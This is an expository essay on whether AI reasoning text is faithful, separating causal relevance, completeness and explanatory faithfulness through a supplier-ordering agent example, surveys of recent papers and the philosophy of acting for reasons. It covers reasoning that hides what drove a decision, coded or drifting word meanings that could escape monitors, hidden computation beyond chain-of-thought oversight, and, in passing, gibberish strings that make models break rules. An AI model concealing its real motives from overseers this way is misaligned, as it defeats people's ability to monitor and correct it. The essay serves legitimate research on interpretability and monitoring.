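# Causal relevance, completeness and explanatory faithfulness of AI reasoning text

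## Three properties of a model's written reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. Engineers read this text to find out why a system made a mistake, and safety researchers read it for signs that a system is about to do harm. Both uses assume that the text is connected to what the system does, but it could be connected in several ways. The text might influence the answer, mention everything that influenced the answer, or help a reader predict what the system would do in a slightly different situation. Text can have one of these properties without the others, and much of the disagreement about whether to trust written reasoning comes from confusing these properties.

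A language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and computes a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The prompt is the text the model starts from, such as a user's question and any accompanying instructions and documents. Reasoning text is what the model writes between the prompt and its answer. Most papers call it the chain of thought, or CoT, and some call it a trace.

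When a system acts instead of answering, it produces a tool call in place of the answer. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request that names a tool and gives the necessary details. Other software carries out the request and feeds the result back into the sequence. The model generates a tool call the same way it generates other text, but unlike an ordinary answer, the call can send an email, write a file or update a record. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop of such calls.

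Early models produced reasoning text mainly when a user asked for it, with a phrase like "think step by step". Reasoning models produce it by default because developers train them to do so with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The company DeepSeek described one such procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the designated markers. Training then favoured attempts that scored above their group's average. During training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning texts grew much longer.

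DeepSeek put no constraint on what the reasoning said. Text that led to right answers earned more reward, which gives some reason to expect that the text helps the model reach them, but nothing in the reward favoured text that reported everything that influenced the answer. The first version of the model mixed languages, which made its reasoning hard to read. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language because people prefer text they can read, although this slightly reduced performance. This readability is not evidence that the text is accurate.

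Users may not see a model's actual reasoning text. Anthropic states that the text in Claude's thinking blocks is a summary, never the raw chain of thought. The full reasoning accompanies the summary in encrypted form. A finding about the raw text therefore may not hold for the summary, and vice versa.

### The supplier agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to order supplies. The prompt gives prices and delivery times for two suppliers, A and B, and mentions in passing that the manager likes supplier B. The agent's reasoning text compares the two on price and delivery and concludes that B is the better choice. It does not mention the manager. The agent then makes a tool call to order from B.

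The text is causally relevant if changing it would change the order. To test this, an experimenter could keep the prompt the same, replace the text with one whose conclusion favours A, and let the model continue from there. If the agent now orders from A, the text was causally relevant. If it still orders from B, this particular change made no difference, probably because of a direct path, which is an influence of the prompt on the order that does not pass through the text.

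Reasoning text can be causally relevant even if its argument has no effect on the model's decision. For example, an agent might order from B after any few hundred words of reasoning, sensible or not, and from A when it has to order at once. The text affects the order because the extra tokens give the model more room to compute, not because of the argument about price and delivery. Content relevance excludes this case by requiring that the text influence the order through what it says, and not merely through its presence, length or format. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) raises a related worry that a model could come to use words differently from the way people do, by drift or because training rewarded some hidden code. The wording would then affect the order, but the argument a human reader finds in it would not.

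A text is complete if it mentions every factor that made a significant difference to the order. If the agent would have ordered from B just as readily without the prompt's remark about the manager, leaving the remark out of the text doesn't make it incomplete. Otherwise, the omission makes the text incomplete, however good its argument. Two agents could therefore produce identical transcripts, one complete and the other incomplete, and readers couldn't tell which was which from the text alone.

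How large a difference counts as significant is partly a matter of choice. Siegel and colleagues object to tests that register a factor only when it changes the model's top answer. Such a test counts a factor that moves a probability from 49% to 51% but ignores one that moves it from 1% to 49%. A remark that raised the chance of an order from B by that much surely belongs in a complete account, even if A remained slightly more likely. They also note that a model could easily make its explanation complete by copying in its entire prompt, but the reader would not learn which parts mattered.

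Explanatory faithfulness is the property that the copied prompt lacks. A text has it if an observer who reads the text can predict what the model would do in related cases better than an observer who has not read it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns this into a measurement. One model answers a question and explains its answer, a second model uses the explanation to predict how the first will answer a related question, and the score reflects how much the explanation helped. The comparison is essential, since anyone could guess that a purchasing agent will avoid a supplier that triples its prices. For the supplier agent the related cases might be that B becomes the dearer of the two, or that the manager turns out to like A. A reader of the text will expect the order to follow price and delivery. If it mostly does, the text has helped. If the order follows the manager's taste,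 the text has made the reader's predictions worse. (Siegel and colleagues use the phrase "explanatory faithfulness" too, but for the broader question of whether an explanation reflects the decision process, and their test looks at which factors it mentions. That is closer to completeness.)

A text can have some of these properties and lack others. If the manager's remark makes the model write a text in favour of B, and the order then follows whatever the text concludes, the text is causally relevant through its content but incomplete. If the text lists price, delivery and the manager's taste, but the order would have gone to B whatever the text said, the text is complete but causally irrelevant. Even a complete text that did influence the order may be a poor guide to the next one, because a list of three factors doesn't show which of them wins when they conflict. And a note written after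 the order, which cannot have caused it, might predict later orders very well. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows that a slightly different set of requirements is also logically independent. For example, a chain of thought can be necessary for the answer while leaving out information from the prompt that mattered.

### One word for all of them

Researchers have called each of these properties faithfulness, a term older than reasoning models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished it from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Their example is a system in which developers train a separate component on human-written explanations to justify each decision. Its justifications will sound right, but nothing ties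 them to how the system reached the decision. They thought confusing plausibility with faithfulness was dangerous, and imagined a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made that prediction.

The supplier agent's text is plausible in this sense. A good buyer would consider price and delivery, so a text that cites them will satisfy a reader whether or not they influenced the order. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether the explanation was accurate would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

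They were less definite about what faithfulness is. They found no consistent formal definition in the literature, and asked what a model's "reasoning process" is and how to compare two of them. They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's behaviour. They wanted a graded notion that would let people judge when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

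The explanations Jacovi and Goldberg considered mostly described a decision from outside it, such as heat-maps showing which input words mattered. A heat-map does not cause the decision it explains, but reasoning text comes before the answer and might cause it, which added a new question to the study of faithfulness. By 2024, Siegel and colleagues could distinguish research on whether an explanation reflects the decision process from research on what they called causal faithfulness, which also covers whether the prediction depends on the text.

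Papers still define faithfulness differently. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. They propose to test this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes, which is a test of causal relevance. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt that quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's definition to the model and warns it against presenting as its reasoning something that is not, or leaving out something causally important. The second warning is a demand for completeness. For robots, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) separates "mechanistic" faithfulness, where the written reasoning must be a causal step leading to the action, from "behavioral" faithfulness, which an observer can assess from the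 text alone. Given these differences, it is unsurprising that different measures of faithfulness give different results on the same data, as *Lie to Me* (2026) reports from earlier work.

### The four conditions of Barez and colleagues

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more elaborate account in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call an explanation faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified causal picture that gets the important parts right. The text need not report every internal step. They name four conditions that together make a chain of thought a faithful explanation: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. These overlap with the properties defined above, but some correspond only loosely.

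One definition of causal relevance applies to individual steps. An assertion is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Negating a sentence hardly affects its length or format, so this in effect tests whether the content matters. The test can mislead when applied one sentence at a time. Suppose a model's reasoning says that supplier B is cheaper and that it delivers faster, and either advantage would be enough to win B the order. Negating either sentence alone leaves the choice unchanged, so both fail the test, although together they may have produced that choice.

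Causal dependence requires the conclusion to depend on the reasoning. This sounds like causal relevance for the text as a whole, but the example that Barez and colleagues give shows a failure of completeness. A model has to add the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt contains a false hint that they add up to 32. The model copies 32 into its last written step and answers 32, without mentioning the hint. The answer may very well depend on the text, because a different last step might have led to a different answer, but the text doesn't say where the 32 came from. The same applies to the supplier agent whose text favours B because of the manager's remark. Barez and colleagues would presumably say that its order lacks causal dependence, since the stated reasons are not the fundamental ones, yet an experimenter who changed the text would see the order change.

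There is little to dispute in their completeness condition. It asks the text to disclose all critical causal aspects, which is close to asking for every factor that made a significant difference. But they add that we may rely on complete reasoning to predict the model's behaviour, and they set no separate condition for prediction. Completeness is not enough for prediction, because a text may name every factor and still leave the reader unable to say what the agent will do when the cheaper supplier is the one the manager dislikes. A text that omits a factor can also improve predictions in all the cases where that factor stays the same.

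Soundness is separate from all three properties. Reasoning is sound if it is correct by the standards of logic, law or whatever applies. Suppose an agent adds up B's charges wrongly, concludes that B is cheaper and orders from B for that reason. Its reasoning is unsound, but the text may still be causally relevant, complete and a good guide to the agent's future mistakes. Nwadike and colleagues treat soundness as a separate property, which they call validity, and point out that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues made procedural correctness half of their definition of faithfulness. In the 2026 version they concede that soundness is not strictly required, because the model can itself reason incorrectly, but they then call all four of their conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary. It is hard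 to reconcile these two statements. The concession seems right, since without it an accurate record of a model's mistake would count as unfaithful. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes a common usage with the same confusion, in which reasoning counts as faithful if its steps and answer match the correct ones. The paper observes that this involves no causal dependence.

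### How many papers rely on the text

Barez and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers treat reasoning text as an account of what the model computes. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. The language model GPT-4o then graded each paper using its abstract, the opening of its introduction, its discussion and limitations, and the text around every sentence containing a word from a list about interpretability, explainability or transparency. Papers with none of these words automatically received the lowest grade.

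There were five grades. L0 papers make no claim that reasoning text makes a model interpretable. L1 papers make the claim only in passing, and deleting it would change nothing of substance. L2 papers show the text to people as an explanation, but no method or argument depends on its accuracy. L3 papers use a method that does depend on it, such as diagnosing a model's errors by reading its reasoning. L4 papers rely on the text for safety or for a decision to deploy, as with human oversight or the detection of deception. To separate L3 and L4 from the lower grades, GPT-4o's instructions included this question: if someone proved that reasoning text does not reflect the model's computation, which claims in the paper would become false?

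Under this grading, 18.6% of the papers were at L3 and 3.1% at L4, which add up to the headline figure of 21.7%. Another 15.2% were at L2. The share at L3 or L4 was higher in medicine and autonomous robotics, and it did not decline over the period. The July 2025 version of the paper used the same selection rules and dates but a simpler three-class scheme, and its results are worth comparing with these.

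| Field | July 2025 version: reasoning text presented as making the system interpretable | 2026 version: graded L3 or L4 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 244 of 1,000 (24.4%) | 217 of 1,000 (21.7%) |
| Medicine | 16 of 42 (38%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Autonomous vehicles (2025) or robots (2026) | 17 of 27 (63%) | 14 of 37 (38%) |
| Law (2025) or law and finance (2026) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

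The overall figure changed little, but the figure for autonomous systems fell from 63% to 38%. This must be partly because the boundaries of the fields changed along with the grades. The figures for law are based on 13 papers or fewer, which is too few to support any conclusion.

A human annotator graded 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's grades, and the results give more reason for caution. The two agreed to within one grade on 80% of the papers. That standard is lenient, because it counts an L2 from the human and an L3 from GPT-4o as agreement, even though the headline figure depends on the boundary between those grades. The annotator gave lower grades to 10 papers that GPT-4o put in L3 or L4, and graded nine of them L0. If the sample resembled the whole collection, GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 papers in L3 or L4, so the true share could be well below 21.7%, depending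 on how many such papers it missed.

Most of these disagreements involved papers that use reasoning text inside a method, for example as a basis for reward, without claiming that it makes the model interpretable. The annotator put them at L0, but the instructions to GPT-4o list rewarding individual reasoning steps as an example of L3, so its labels were partly defensible. The difficulty goes back to the question of what would become false if the text did not "reflect" the computation, because a text can fail to do so in several ways. A method that rewards correct steps may need only soundness. Diagnosing a model's errors from its text requires that the content of the text played some part in them, while an overseer looking for a hidden motive needs the text to mention it. The finding that models often don't mention hints planted in their prompts is therefore a problem for the overseer, but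 it has little bearing on the method that rewards correct steps.

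## Why a model's reading of its own text does not settle the question

A language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, including the ones it generated itself. This fact, called self-conditioning, does not settle whether the model's reasoning text guides what it does. When the supplier agent places its order, the model computes that order from a sequence that includes its earlier comparison of A and B. One might infer that the comparison must guide the order, and that no experiments are needed because every such model works this way.

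A model might read its own text without using it, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think this cannot happen on hard tasks. In a single pass through its layers, a model can perform only a limited number of successive steps. A task that takes more steps requires somewhere to store intermediate results, and the text is the only place available. If the model could not have reached its answer without the text, it must have used the text.

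Both versions of the argument start from true premises, but neither shows that the answer depends on the reasons a reader finds in the text.

### From the prompt and the text to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. The model's weights, fixed during training, determine how each layer computes them. Most of this computation happens separately at each token's position. The exception is attention, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes as a weighted combination of information from other tokens, with the more relevant ones counting for more. When a model generates text, attention draws only on tokens already in the sequence. The model computes the probabilities for the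 next token from the top layer's activations at the last position.

When the supplier agent is about to write the supplier's name in its tool call, attention at that position draws on activations from the reasoning text and from the prompt, which contains the prices, the delivery times and the remark about the manager. For fixed weights, the tokens determine these activations. Software usually stores them to save time, but it could recompute them exactly from the tokens, as Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens*. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a language model as a memoryless process, which gives the same probabilities for the same sequence however the sequence was produced. If an experimenter wrote the comparison of A and B and inserted it, the model would continue exactly as if it had generated those words itself.

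The prompt is still in the model's context when it writes its answer. The remark about the manager can influence the order even if the reasoning text never mentions it, because attention at the order's position can draw on the remark directly. The architecture always provides this direct path, and the weights determine how much influence it has.

The prompt can also affect the order by a less obvious direct path. When the model processes the word "delivery" in its own text, attention at that position draws on the prompt too. The activations there may encode that the manager likes B, and the model can draw on them when it writes the order, although the word has nothing to do with the manager. If an experimenter deleted the remark from the prompt but kept the text word for word, the activations at "delivery" would change. So measuring strong attention to the reasoning text does not establish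 that the model uses the words.

The words add information that the earlier activations lack, because the model assigns its probabilities before the software picks a token. If "A" and "B" were both likely at some point in the comparison, only the token itself records which one was picked, and everything afterwards continues from it.

Tokens are also the only way for a result from a high layer to get back to the lowest layer. Attention passes information only to later positions and higher layers, which limits how many steps a model can perform in succession without a new token. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate an upper bound on this number for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting simple operations such as adding two numbers. The bound for the largest model is 11,662 operations in succession, and by their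 formula doubling the length of the sequence adds only 20. A model that writes down a result and reads it back can perform up to that many operations again. Self-conditioning therefore establishes that the text is available to later steps and that the sampled words can change them.

### Three programs that read everything

Imagine replacing the agent's last step with a simple program. The prompt says that A charges $100 and delivers in five days, while B charges $90 and delivers in three. The reasoning text ends by recommending B. Here are three programs that each read the whole transcript and output a supplier:

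- The letter counter counts the letters in the reasoning text, multiplies the count by zero, adds the result to both prices and picks the cheaper supplier.
- The presence checker looks for any reasoning text at all. If it finds some, it picks the cheaper supplier in the prompt. Otherwise it picks the supplier that the prompt lists first, which is A.
- The recommendation follower searches the text for a recommendation and obeys it. If it finds none, it picks A.

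| Reasoning text | Letter counter | Presence checker | Recommendation follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, recommending B | B | B | B |
| Rewritten to recommend A | B | B | A |
| Replaced with dots | B | B | A |
| Deleted | B | A | A |

On the original transcript, all three programs order from B and compute that order from a sequence that includes the text. The premise of the self-conditioning argument is therefore true of all three, but only the recommendation follower responds to the text's content.

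The letter counter handles every letter of the text, but no change to the text would change its order. Something similar can happen in a transformer. Attention gives every earlier position some weight, but that weight may be tiny, and later layers can cancel the information it lets through. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), the earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, sketches a model that answers "Yes" to any question about prime numbers, whatever its reasoning text says.

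For the presence checker, the text is causally relevant but not content relevant. Deleting the text changes the order, but replacing it with a page of dots would not. A language model could depend on its text in a similar way because each added token gives it more room to compute, and Levy and colleagues note that the amount of room does not depend on what the token is. An experimenter who only deleted the text could not tell the presence checker from the recommendation follower.

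A language model might resemble any of these programs, and which one it resembles may vary by task. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this point with causal diagrams in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*. The design lets the prompt influence both the text and the answer, and lets the text influence the answer, but a trained model may not use all of these connections. They put wrong digits into the reasoning text of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 2% on school word problems, but only from 78% to 76% on sums of long numbers. The model was conditioning on its own text in both cases, so that conditioning cannot explain the difference.

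### When the text matters but its argument does not

The recommendation follower uses the recommendation in the text but not the comparison of price and delivery. It would order from B just as readily if the text said "B has a pleasant name, so order from B". A language model can likewise copy its answer from the last line of its text, in which case changing that line changes the order but changing the comparison above it does not. The same question then applies to the last line, which the model generated from the prompt and the earlier text. It may have ignored the comparison at that point, or used only the fact that there was one. Millière and Buckner say that when a person writes out a proof, the result of one step is a key part of the input to the next, but that this is not necessarily so in a model.

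Another possibility is that the text and the order have a common cause. Suppose the remark about the manager inclines the model towards B before it has written anything. That inclination leads the text to conclude in favour of B, and it also affects the order directly. The text and the order will then always agree, and a reader will naturally conclude that the text led to the order. But editing the text would not change the order. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) calls such a text a post-hoc explanation. This use of the phrase is slightly unusual, because the text comes after the decision but before the answer. The paper also says that real models probably do a mixture of reasoning and explaining, which seems likely, because an early inclination and the text can both contribute to the order. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) are among those who have looked inside models for such early decisions.

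The model may also use words in a different sense from the reader's, a worry Siegel and colleagues raised about drifting or coded language. For example, training might have led the supplier agent to write "reliable" of any supplier that someone in authority likes. The word would then give later steps information about the manager, while a reader took it to be about deliveries. Editing the text would not necessarily expose this, because replacing "reliable" with "unreliable" might well switch the order to A, just as it would if the model used the word in the reader's sense.

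Changing the reasoning text can change the order even if the model only copies the text's last line or uses its words in a private sense. Showing that the text is causally relevant therefore rules out neither possibility. Whether a model that copies a recommendation is guided by reasons depends on one's account of guidance.

### Tasks that need the text

Korbak and colleagues' version of the argument handles some of these possibilities better. If a task takes more successive steps than the model can perform between tokens, a model that reliably solves it cannot be ignoring its text or relying only on the text's presence. A fixed string of dots gives the model more positions to compute at, but it carries no results back to the bottom layer.

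Korbak and colleagues say their argument guarantees only that the text contains some information the model uses. It doesn't guarantee that people can understand that information, or that nothing else mattered. A model could work through a long plan in its text and still choose the plan's goal for reasons that never appear there. Korbak and colleagues also concede that some dangerous actions may not require much reasoning. The supplier agent's decision involves only two prices, two delivery times and a remark, so the argument from hard tasks doesn't apply to it.

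One reply to the worry that a model's words have private meanings is that models first learn to predict human writing. A model that used "reliable" in an odd sense would predict that writing badly, so the ordinary sense should be the default. This is a good reason to expect shared meaning, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that it weakens when later training adds other incentives, such as rewarding text for leading to right answers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, build the same idea into a measure of how many successive steps a model can take without writing. They treat tokens as readable if their meanings come from this first stage of training, even if later training makes the text illegible in practice. Their measure is useful for comparing designs before anyone trains them, but a low score does not mean that a reader would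 understand the text.

Recent models have also made it harder to say which tasks need the text. In September, Fortune (2026) described reports that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", running the same layers more than once before each token. As Raschka explains, this adds hidden computation just as ordinary extra layers do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique. According to Sheffield and colleagues, he put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as writing that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". If both Pachocki and Greenblatt are right, what models can do without writing has grown much faster than their depth, and calculating depth does not reliably predict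 which tasks need the text.

Other designs would let long calculations continue from token to token without passing through the words. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), for example, describes a model that feeds activations from one position into the next as it generates. Such a model would still condition on every word it wrote.

### Stored state or an account of reasoning

Levy and colleagues accept that reasoning tokens help models reach their answers, but they think it is a mistake to read the tokens as an explanation. They regard the tokens as state, the stored information from which a process continues. They compare the process to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard when the person's memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. Much of what the person works out never reaches the board, and the notes only need to make sense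 to the person who wrote them.

Their main example is a program that computes Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number follows from all the earlier ones by a fixed rule. To find the sixth, the program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and finally 42. It needs the first five numbers to get to 42, but few people would call them an explanation of how it got there, because the program never writes down the rule. The program also doesn't have to write down every result. If it computed two numbers at a time and wrote down only the second, it would write just 1, 5 and 42. It could also add ten to each number before writing it and subtract ten when reading it back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and still give the right answer.

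These examples show that state need not be an account of the computation, but it may still be informative about it. In the uncoded version, the reader takes 5 to mean five, and the program uses it as five. A reader who knows the rule can check whether a program is using the written numbers by changing the 5 to a 6. A program that applies the rule to the written numbers will then write 16 next, while one that looks up each number in a table by its position will still write 14. If it writes 16, the numbers are content relevant and help the reader predict the program's behaviour, even though they omit the rule. Levy and colleagues go further and take it as settled that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. They rely on experiments for this, as they must, because the idea of state is compatible with the tokens being either faithful or unfaithful.

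The description of the tokens as the sole carrier of information between steps is true of the whole sequence, but that sequence includes the prompt. The problem stays on the whiteboard throughout, so the notes might contribute nothing. The letter counter has exactly the same "state" as the recommendation follower. The memory resets are also a little misleading. The person using the whiteboard loses everything unwritten, whereas a transformer's earlier activations remain available at later positions, either stored or recomputed exactly. An unwritten calculation at one word can therefore still contribute to a later one, within the limit set by the model's depth.

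Levy and colleagues leave open whether natural language is special. A private code might require extra computation or go against what the model learned from human writing, in which case the state would tend to mean roughly what it appears to mean. But they also see a conflict between using the text to continue a calculation and using it to explain the calculation, since the best notes for the first may not be the best description for the second. The supplier agent needs only "B wins" to place the order, but a reader would also want to know about the manager. This is a reason to expect incomplete text even from a model that uses words in their ordinary sense.

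### The case against calling it thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to stop calling these tokens thoughts or reasoning traces, because they think the words encourage people to trust answers they should not. In one of their own studies, people who saw the reasoning text or a summary of it trusted the model's answers more, whether or not the answers were right. The words also encourage weak inferences. For example, DeepSeek highlighted a moment when its model wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but Kambhampati and colleagues object that the model has no such internal state to change, and that its next run differs from the last only by one more token in the input.

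They are right that the word "aha" alone is poor evidence of a realisation, but their objection proves less than they suggest. Something in the activations made "aha" a likely next token, possibly the detection of an error. The model can still read those activations afterwards, and the new token can change its later calculations. The model may also have written "aha" because people often do at such points in their working. We cannot tell which explanation is correct just from how transformers are designed.

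Their most striking evidence comes from models that do well with meaningless text. In *Beyond Semantics*, researchers trained transformers to solve mazes using records of a standard search algorithm. When they paired each training maze with a record from a different maze, the models did as well or better. Accuracy dipped only when they mixed correct and swapped records, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than a relevant one. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. These experiments show that some of the logically possible gaps in the self-conditioning argument actually occur. But the maze models learned from text that was useless by design, so they are weak evidence about how models use text that could help them.

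As an alternative to thought, Kambhampati and colleagues tentatively suggest that reasoning text works as an addition to the prompt. For a given task there may be some extra text that makes a correct answer more likely:

P(correct answer | prompt + extra text) > P(correct answer | prompt)

Training teaches the model to write text that makes the right output more likely. This text need not be readable. Strings of gibberish, for example, can get a model to break its rules. This seems a fair description of what training rewards, but it is compatible with the view that content matters, because the inequality doesn't explain why the extra text helps. "B is cheaper" might make the right order more likely precisely because of what it says about B.

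Højer's description of a model as a memoryless process has the same limitation. He concludes from it that apparent reasoning reflects statistical regularities and that "inference" would be a better word. But all three supplier programs are memoryless too, and they treat the text in quite different ways, so a description of the whole process can be true and still leave out the differences in dispute. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is concluding that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them.

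Some defenders of the word "reasoning" have been no more careful. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind one of its mathematical proofs. OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, not the raw chain of thought. Even the raw text would have shown only that the steps were good, not that the model had used them to reach its result.

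Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their criticism because a tool call has to mean something outside the model. When the agent orders from B, the purchasing software must match "B" to the right company, and the order may be irreversible. No outside system constrains the meaning of the comparison that precedes the order. Kambhampati and colleagues ultimately claim only that reasoning text can have a meaning people can interpret, but does not have to. This claim is correct and is enough to defeat the argument from self-conditioning. But it does not support their advice to stop looking for such meaning, since a particular model's text on a particular task may have it.

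## What it takes for deliberation to guide an action

Philosophers have long asked what makes an action one that a person does for a reason. Their answers disagree on much the same points that separate causal relevance, completeness and explanatory faithfulness, so each implies something about what reasoning text must be like to guide what a model does. Self-conditioning establishes only that a thinker has taken in a thought, and none of these answers treats that as enough for acting for a reason.

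These accounts concern people's beliefs, wants and thoughts, so they need some adapting to apply to the supplier agent. Its reasoning text seems closest to deliberation, the weighing of considerations that sometimes comes before a decision. People also do many things for reasons without deliberating, as a driver probably does when braking at a red light. Likewise, a model's activations might encode reasons of some kind for an action even if its reasoning text contributed nothing. The question here is only whether the considerations in the agent's text guided this order.

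The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason favours an action, a motivating reason is one in light of which the agent acts, and an explanatory reason helps explain the action without necessarily being either. Othello has no normative reason to kill Desdemona, but her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason. Iago's lies are an explanatory reason, but Othello doesn't act in light of them because he doesn't know they are lies. For the supplier agent, B's lower price is a normative reason to choose B, whatever the agent does. We want to know whether it was also a motivating reason, or whatever a model has in place of one.

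### Having a reason and acting on it

Before 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Donald Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus, with his essay that year, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". On Davidson's analysis, a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as wanting to save money, and a belief that this action is of that kind.

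A person can have a desire and a belief that favor an action, and perform that action, yet not perform it for that reason. Suppose a buyer wants to save money and knows that supplier B is cheaper, but orders from B to help her cousin, who owns it. Either motive would make sense of her order. In Davidson's view, she ordered from B because she wanted to help her cousin, meaning that this wish caused the order and her wish to save money did not. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes needs another way to explain why she acted for one reason and not the other.

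The supplier agent's text may be like the buyer's wish to save money, a good reason that happened to be present. Davidson's account therefore requires the text to have a causal role, but it doesn't require completeness. The buyer could have had both motives and mentioned one. The reason doesn't have to be a good one either. In one of Davidson's examples, a man who wants to go to England boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. He acted on his belief even though it was false. Davidson also pointed out that a single act has many descriptions, and a reason may explain it under only one of them. An order from B might save money and also please the manager. If the agent placed it to save money, the manager's pleasure is a result of the order, not an influence the text omitted.

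Davidson's requirement matches causal relevance closely but not exactly. Suppose the text recommended B, and this led to the order from B. If the text had recommended A, the manager's remark would have produced the same order by the direct path. Changing the text would then not have changed the order, even though the text produced it. An edit that makes no difference is therefore evidence that the text had no causal role, but not proof.

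Being caused by a reason is not enough either. In a 1973 essay, Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief would have justified letting go, and they caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Brewer comments that it would be misleading, at best, to say that the climber dropped his partner because he was fed up with holding the weight.

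Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the usual response is to add a clause that excludes it. Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, states the result as a definition. Someone does a thing intentionally if and only if there is some feature F such that:

- they have a favourable attitude towards actions with F,
- they believe that this action has F, and
- the attitude and the belief cause the action in the right way.

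The supplier agent's reasoning text could cause its order through a deviant chain. Suppose the text argues for B at length, mentioning B twenty times, and this repetition alone makes "B" the most likely name to come next. The text gives a reason to order from B and causes the order, but twenty complaints about B would have had the same effect.

It is hard to say what the right way is. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* reviews several attempts. One requires events to follow the agent's plan. But plans leave out most details, and every course of events departs from the plan a little, so this doesn't separate deviant cases from ordinary ones. Another leaves the matter to science, assuming that neurophysiologists will one day describe the normal route from wants to movements. Keil replies that there is no distinction in nature between normal and deviant chains, since both obey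 the same laws. Davidson himself gave up on spelling out the right way, and Keil thinks he was right to. Anyone who hopes to settle the question by tracing influences inside a language model faces the same difficulty. Even with a complete map of the route from text to order, they would still need a standard for which routes count as guidance.

### The soprano's words

The twenty mentions of B resemble an example from Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A soprano sings a high note and a glass shatters. The glass would have shattered even if her words had meant something else or nothing. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* draws two requirements from Dretske's discussion. If reasons explain behaviour, their meaning as such must be relevant to the explanation, and this relevance must be causal. Content relevance requires the same of reasoning text. An experimenter could test this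 by reversing only the argument and keeping the length, the format and the number of times each supplier appears the same.

Dretske worried that nothing could meet his demands. In a passage that *It Is What You Think* quotes, he describes the fear that events with meanings may cause other things to happen, although "the fact that they mean what they do" explains none of these effects. The worry is easy to see in a language model, because its layers multiply numbers without using meanings at any step.

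He answered by looking at how a system came to be organised as it is. Suppose an animal has learned to flee from a smell that regularly came with a predator. A brain state now triggers its flight, and that state came to do so because it indicated a predator. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why the brain works this way. The supplier agent might have a similar history. Sentences like "B is cheaper" may usually have been true during training, and orders that followed them may have earned reward because the sentences were true. The meaning of the sentence would then help explain why it now leads to an order from B. If training had instead rewarded orders from whichever supplier the text named most often, the meaning would not help explain why the sentence leads to that order.

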